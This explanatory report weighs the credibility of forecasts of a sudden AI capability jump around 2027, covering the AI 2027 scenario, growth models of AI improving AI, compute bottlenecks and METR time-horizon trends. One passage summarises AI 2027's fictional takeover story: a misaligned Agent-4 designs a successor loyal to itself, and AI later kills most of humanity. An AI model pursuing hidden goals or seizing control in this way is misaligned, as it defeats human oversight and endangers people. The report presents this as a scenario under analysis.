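# How credible are forecasts of a sudden jump in AI capability around 2027?

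## What these forecasts claim

Some forecasters expect progress in artificial intelligence (AI), which has been fast but fairly steady, to become much faster around 2027. Their main reason is that AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, so each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this forecast, a scenario that runs month by month through 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026.

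On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Mowshowitz recorded in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that other commentators had shortened their forecasts by early December, though many sceptics remained.

### Jumps, feedback and thresholds

People who predict a sudden transition can mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one meaning may count for nothing towards another.

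Some forecasts describe a single model that scores far above the trend set by earlier models. A modest case occurred in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as lying above the company's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Such a jump need not repeat, and the next model may fall back to the earlier trend.

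Other forecasters expect progress itself to accelerate, as AI speeds up research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't require any single model to be far better than those released around the same time. Either a single jump or a few months of accelerating progress would count as a discrete capability transition, which is a change in what AI can do that is large and fast compared with the earlier trend.

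Capability can also rise steadily while its effects arrive suddenly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An employer who would never hand over the job at 37% might well do so at 90%. Employment could then fall sharply even though capability had risen steadily, so a wave of layoffs would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

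### How developers make a model, and what speeds them up

A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) starts as a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text across roughly an internet's worth of writing, and developers adjust the weights to reduce its errors. For example, it learns to follow "Pleased to meet" with "you". Developers then train the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well.

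Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue, is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data to learn from. Much of the disagreement about 2027 is over how much that difficulty will limit AI progress.

Developers can improve models by using more computation in training or by finding better algorithms. Effective compute multiplies the two gains together. If a company trains with four times the computation, and its new algorithms need only a third as much to reach the same capability, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The measure is convenient, but the size of the algorithmic gain depends on the chosen test of capability, and the AI Futures Project conceded in its August 2026 update that treating training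 compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Two further quantities are easy to mix up. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work, so 2x means that the work takes half the time. The pace of progress is how fast overall AI capability improves compared with an earlier period. A made-up example shows how far apart they can be:

- Coding fills half of a research project's time. Choosing experiments and waiting for them to run fills the rest.
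- A 2x uplift in coding cuts the project to three-quarters of its former length, so research goes 1.33 times as fast.
- Better algorithms supply about half of AI progress, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, and growth in computation supplies the other half, at its usual rate.
- Overall progress therefore speeds up to only about 1.17x.

With these proportions, even instantaneous coding would raise the pace of progress to no more than 1.5x. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7x pace of progress is a much bigger change than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. Their 1.7x figure comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x.

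### The AI 2027 scenario

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. The multiplier in the table is how many times faster OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress than its staff would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coding agent | 1.5x |
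| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at building experiments | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Many Agent-3 copies, which do most of the research | 10x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | about 50x |

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the multiplier on algorithmic progress only from 3x to 4x, because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its coders could write, and extra coding brings diminishing returns. By June the multiplier is 10x, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because the supply of computing power grows no faster than before.

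A high multiplier also might not last. *AI 2027* considers a sudden 100x multiplier. If the cost of training a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would start halving every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit diminishing returns and then physical limits.

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and fear of losing the race influences every American decision from then on. In October, a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story branches depending on their decision.

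In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives in December 2027. In mid-2030, AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read, which reduces the multiplier from 70x to 20x. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending, with a small committee of executives and officials in control.

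The sudden jump in AI 2027 rests mostly on feedback, with AI speeding up its own development. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computation, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 it projects faster progress to allow for AI's own contribution, and it warns that the climb from research engineer to superhuman at everything could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Breakthroughs and threshold effects play smaller parts. Agent-3 depends on algorithmic breakthroughs, one of which lets a model carry its reasoning forward in a richer form than written text. The threshold effect comes in July, when OpenBrain releases a cheap version and the hiring of new programmers nearly stops. A reader could doubt the breakthroughs and still accept the feedback argument, or the reverse.

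### Which milestone?

The AI Futures Project now states its forecasts as dates for named milestones, and three of them matter most.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the **Automated Coder (AC)** milestone as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Humans may still be useful at that point. The scenario's "superhuman coder" is similar but somewhat stronger.

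**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AC writes the code for an experiment but may be poor at deciding which experiment to run. A SAR differs from an AC in having this research taste, but it may know little about running a hospital or arguing a case in court. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as "very rough". In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power.

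Forecasters give these milestones different odds. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC in under a year and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three, leaving 40% for it taking longer or never happening. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR was likely in 2027, but the probabilities they gave for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A headline that turns "AI will automate coding by 2027" into "AI will replace professionals by 2027" therefore skips two uncertain steps. Even TED-AI is defined by what AI can do, so it could exist inside one company well before ordinary employers use it.

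### The most likely year and the middle year

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that, when it was published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and their medians were somewhat later. A median here is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years and "never". The chances add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. The mode is 2027, so the forecaster can truthfully call it the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that the event will not happen then.

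Forecasts of AI milestones tend to be lopsided, because an event can come only a little earlier than expected but might come decades later. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding put the 10th percentile in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. When the AI 2027 scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

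The team wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which probably also sped up its timeline. If each of several steps will most likely take three months but might take years, adding up the most likely lengths gives a total well below the median time for the whole sequence.

### If nobody slows down

Since the August 2026 update, the group's forecasts have explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Before the August update, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

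The forecast assumes that AI development is not substantially slowed, but the forecasters want it to be. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group was calling for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, and that Larsen suggested the transition take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Their follow-up scenario, *AI 2040*, depicts such a deal. If governments or companies hold development back and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Making the forecast conditional is reasonable, but people could later dispute whether the condition was met unless someone says beforehand how much slowing is "substantial".

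### What would make such a forecast credible

A credible forecast needs a clear event, and the AC and SAR milestones are less clear than they look. Both depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, between all of its human experts and all of its AI. Outsiders would have to infer which a company would choose from signs such as the measured pace of progress. The forecasts are stronger in giving probabilities, which the group publishes with dates so that anyone can see when they change.

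The forecast also needs a sound mechanism. For an intelligence explosion, this means a reason to expect each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even as good ideas become harder to find and experiments compete for computing power. The mechanism must also fit the data, including data its developers had not yet seen. Recent evidence casts doubt on that fit. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. Either METR's estimate of the speedup is too high or the model was wrong in an important way. Lifland and colleagues mostly accept the estimate, but could not say with confidence which part of the model had failed.

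Finally, Alexander, a colleague of Kokotajlo, judges that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 turned out well. But that scenario mostly extended existing trends, and nobody yet has a track record of forecasting what happens once AI takes over AI research.

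## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software gives a company more and better automated researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Most mathematical work on the question adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research drives economic growth.

### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computation, and let E be research effort. The model is:

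growth rate of A ∝ E^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort increases progress at any one time. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

With β = 1 and constant research effort, software that doubles in the first six months would take another 12 months to double again and 24 more to double a third time. Ten doublings would take more than 500 years in total. Companies avoid this slowdown by hiring more researchers, but hiring is slow.

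Full automation removes that limit, because better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers. In the simplest version, E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because research effort also doubles, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table keeps β = 1 and a first doubling time of six months.

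| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. A modest change in r makes the difference between that taking three years and taking ten, so an estimate of r has to be quite precise to be useful.

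With λ = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 46 months, which is impossible for any real process. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so r must eventually fall below 1. The model can indicate whether progress would start to accelerate, but it is a poor guide to how far the acceleration would go.

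The value of r also doesn't determine how large the first jump would be. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a day of human research work corresponds to about 500,000. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, that is enough for 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. A company that suddenly gained such a workforce could make much faster progress even with r below 1, but progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

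### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most direct estimates of r. It measures research effort by the number of published papers and compares this with the rate of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end was just above the threshold. In the other two fields, the intervals extended below the threshold, to 0.73 and 0.38.

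Chan and colleagues averaged across the three fields and used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Companies would then advance as far in roughly five weeks as they now do in a year. This assumes full automation at the start and no shortage of computing power or data.

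Other work supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate of about 1.25 that Erdil and colleagues derived from areas such as computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that returns of this kind may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

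The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because both sides of the calculation rest on rough proxies. Counting language-model papers misses ideas from elsewhere, such as "residual connections", a technique used in modern language models that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. This would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips.

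Even the definition of A is unsettled. If software improvements reduce the computing power needed to run AI, a company can run proportionally more copies, as the model assumes. Existing estimates of r instead measure how much less computing power AI now takes to train. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable AI with the same computing power, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that AI is worth. One brilliant researcher might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, in which case the usual estimates of r are too low.

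Ho and Whitfill used a second method to estimate r, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, and got about 0.96. Both methods are reasonable, but they give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of r describe a world in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked instead whether today's loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiplied together the strengths of its links:

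- Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
- Doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, judging from the fact that both have roughly tripled each year.
- The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra ECI points are enough to double research effort. That requires about 15% more effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported a 4x uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than uplift does.

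However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the return per point to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is an estimate from 2024. A more recent estimate on their list is that it increases tenfold every year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 is reasonable, but the tenfold estimate is also reasonable and would reverse it.

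A loop that passes the test may still stall later. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of developing a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would double and then stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making existing code run faster. The design of a new kind of network is much harder to check.

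### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

The simple growth model leaves out experiments. A million automated researchers may have a million ideas, but they need computing power to find out which ones work. Economists describe such a situation with a production function, which gives the output from any mix of inputs. A common choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on labour L and computing power K, it is:

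pace of research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. If both inputs equal 1 today and computing power stays fixed, doubling labour makes research 1.33 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it 1.82 times as fast. Even unlimited labour makes it only twice as fast, because the term for computing power doesn't shrink.

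When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is L^½ · K^½. A hundred times the labour then gives ten times the speed, and there is no cap. The cap changes enormously over a fairly narrow range of σ:

| Elasticity σ | Fastest possible research with today's computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no cap |

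Removing the cap doesn't guarantee an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that gives labour an exponent of one-third, so a thousand times the labour with the same computing power would make research ten times as fast. The exponent would also cut r to a third, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Progress could still become much faster than today, but it would not keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

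There is little direct evidence on σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it using data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. In the paper's main version, labour and computing power substitute for each other easily. In a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, σ is near zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing by itself. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

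In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues against a tight bottleneck. Economists usually estimate σ from factories and similar businesses, where the ratio of labour to equipment varies by perhaps a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best would make progress six times as fast.

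A deeper problem with the caps in the table is that they assume labour and computing power are in balance today, for which there is little evidence. A comment on Davidson's post illustrates this with an imagined world that has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. The formula would imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers there could go only a few times faster than Bob, but real companies already go vastly faster than that.

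Davidson's most important reply concerns experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues explain why this may not help. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms improve both equally, and the company is still short of chips for experiments. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, which reduced the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

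That history counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because companies had far more chips each year during that period. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year.

### Algorithms that work only at larger scale

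Some algorithms are valuable mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computation but fairly small ones when trained with little. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small experiments may therefore fail to identify the best ideas. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also tend to need the most computation to find and test.

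Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this could stop an intelligence explosion. Let T be training computation and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company obtains more computation, so an automated workforce could keep improving the algorithms without increasing capability.

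They also give the best reply, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. Academic researchers, who have few chips, already look for methods that make better use of small training runs. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips could concentrate on the same problem. We don't know whether enough such methods exist, and past data are little help because frontier companies have never had to work under that constraint for long.

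### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, models the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. It divides the path into three stages but uses the same equations throughout. It runs many simulations with different input values and reports how often each outcome occurs.

**Automating coding.** The first version started from the trend in time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and a guess at the length that would correspond to an AC. It then adjusted the trend for slower growth in computing power and hiring, and for the help AI already gives researchers. The August 2026 version added two other ways to estimate how far away an AC is, using coding uplift and company revenue.

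**Automating research taste.** Once an AC has automated coding, progress depends more on choosing good experiments. The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AC's taste is to begin with, and how quickly its taste improves, which has a large effect. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the three forecasters' median values for the rate of improvement as 2.3, 2.7 and 3. They chose these partly by judgement, though Lifland raised the lowest from 2.1 to 2.3 because of an unpublished evaluation of AI's research taste.

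In the feedback phase, which follows SAR, AI does all the research. More coding help adds little because computing power limits experiments. The fastest simulations rely on a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in AI's taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, are enough to make each doubling of capability faster than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The condition is the same as the earlier comparison of λ and β, with the quality of researchers replacing their number.

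With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, 26% of simulations went from AC to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own probabilities were higher, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

Earlier versions assumed that AI benefits from a better algorithm as soon as researchers find it, but a company must first train a new model with that algorithm. The August 2026 version simulates the leading model's training run, which adds a delay to each round of AI improving AI. A delay of weeks or months slows progress far more when capability would otherwise double every few weeks than when it doubles once a year. The change therefore made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation and had little effect on slower ones.

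The same problem affects the simple growth model. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the λ = 1.2 column above, the sixth doubling takes three months and every later one takes less, so a company would have to finish several doublings within a single training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues, however, that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both experiments and training runs. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through further training instead of starting again. Nobody has shown how far either approach can go. To allow for other delays that the model might have missed, Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, gave a 25% chance that the step from AC to TED-AI must take at least six months.

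The model's detail makes it easier to challenge, because critics can change any input they dispute, but it also makes errors harder to spot. As the developers acknowledge, only some of the inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much on when AC would arrive, and trusted it even less on the speed of takeoff.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It criticises the February version of the AI Futures Model for being extremely sensitive to time horizon. In most runs of the simpler model, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. The two models therefore differ mostly on how soon AI becomes extremely powerful.

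After METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7x. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and SAR followed within months. Also requiring runs to match an estimated 1.2x speedup in May made the forecast slower, because it ruled out many runs in which the acceleration was growing fastest. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a sensible way to update a model, but very few simulations had predicted the speedup. The forecast therefore now relies on the model's most extreme runs, which may have matched for the wrong reasons.

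### Which links the November evidence strengthened

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that people had been treating as one. The first is that AI might automate AI research sooner than expected, and the second is that progress might keep accelerating once it had. The second conclusion depends on a loop with three links, and Davidson judged how much METR's findings strengthened each link.

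In the first link, a higher ECI score leads to more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before. The useful labour AI supplied at Anthropic rose quickly, while ECI scores rose only about as much as they normally would in two years.

The change was slight for the second link, from more labour to more total research effort. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though growth in training computation did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It is little evidence for or against the more plausible view that progress is capped at several times today's pace. Davidson wrote on 12 November that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views, but softened this claim six days later.

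Davidson considers the third link, from research effort to a higher ECI score, a bit stronger. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 was probably unrelated to AI's help, which suggests that the same effort was producing more progress than before.

The judgement on the second link is weakened by a gap in METR's analysis. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling the growth of experimental computing power would speed up overall progress by about 1.24x, without more help from AI. If Anthropic increased its experimental computing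 power faster than before, its acceleration is much weaker evidence that labour can make up for scarce chips.

Davidson concluded that the loop "could still go either way" and was less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues. In early December 2026, people who accepted METR's measurement could therefore still disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster even if the acceleration doesn't continue.

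### From superhuman researcher to expert at everything

The models so far concern AI that is good at AI research. Forecasting TED-AI requires a further step, and Tadepalli argues that this step is where people with long timelines mostly disagree. They can expect a SAR soon and still expect slow progress in other fields, because they think AI companies lack the data to train for those fields. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings give these people little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely.

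AI research is unusually well suited to automation by AI because an automated researcher can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved, all inside a data centre. In biology, an experiment may take weeks because cells have to grow. Feedback is even poorer in fields such as management, where a decision's effects may take years to appear and are hard to separate from other influences.

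Cunningham and colleagues' model splits capability into narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while each improvement added less to broad capability. AI would then improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at messier work. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

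The main reply is that a SAR could work on the data problem. People become experts after seeing far less data than a language model does, so better methods of learning must be possible. If a SAR found some, AI might learn an unfamiliar profession from modest experience. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system pursuing benchmark scores might stumble on such a method and quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But they think AI may be weakest at this kind of breakthrough, which is harder to check than a faster piece of code.

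The AI Futures Model uses a rough conversion from skill at AI research to general ability. This conversion doesn't separately account for the data available in medicine, law or management, so the model cannot show whether a shortage of such data would delay TED-AI by months or by many years.

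## Extrapolating trends in benchmarks, speedup and revenue

Forecasters who distrust models of the feedback loop can extend a trend instead. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what value would mark an Automated Coder (AC), and calculate when the trend will reach it. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on what the quantity measures and on a threshold that can't yet be checked, because nobody has seen an AC.

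Forecasters usually extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but also reports the objection that the benchmark's tasks are unrealistic.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR gives the same software tasks to people and AI systems, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people take. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program checks each answer. Professional software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR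 had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which p is 0.5 and 0.8.

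GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

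A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the AI takes. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do any two-hour job an employer gives it, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons far exceed those OpenAI and Google have measured on their own work.

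### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original dataset, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AGI Progress Journal* records a METR fit from February 2026 of about 123 days for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) reported 3.6 months, after METR had added much longer tasks.

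| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 (models since 2019) | 7 months | 3.3x |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 (2025 only) | 4.4 months | 6.5x |
| METR, February 2026 (models since 2023) | 4.0 months | 7.9x |
| METR, November 2026 (longer tasks added) | 3.6 months | 10x |

Part of the fall in doubling time comes from leaving out older models. In February 2026, METR's fit to the whole series since 2019 still gave 183 days. The February estimate for models since 2023 was also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 100 to 149 days, equivalent to growth of between 5.5x and nearly 13x a year.

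METR (2026) also enlarged its suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks, and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and it warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

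Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and guessed times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope does not change. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the true doubling time shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

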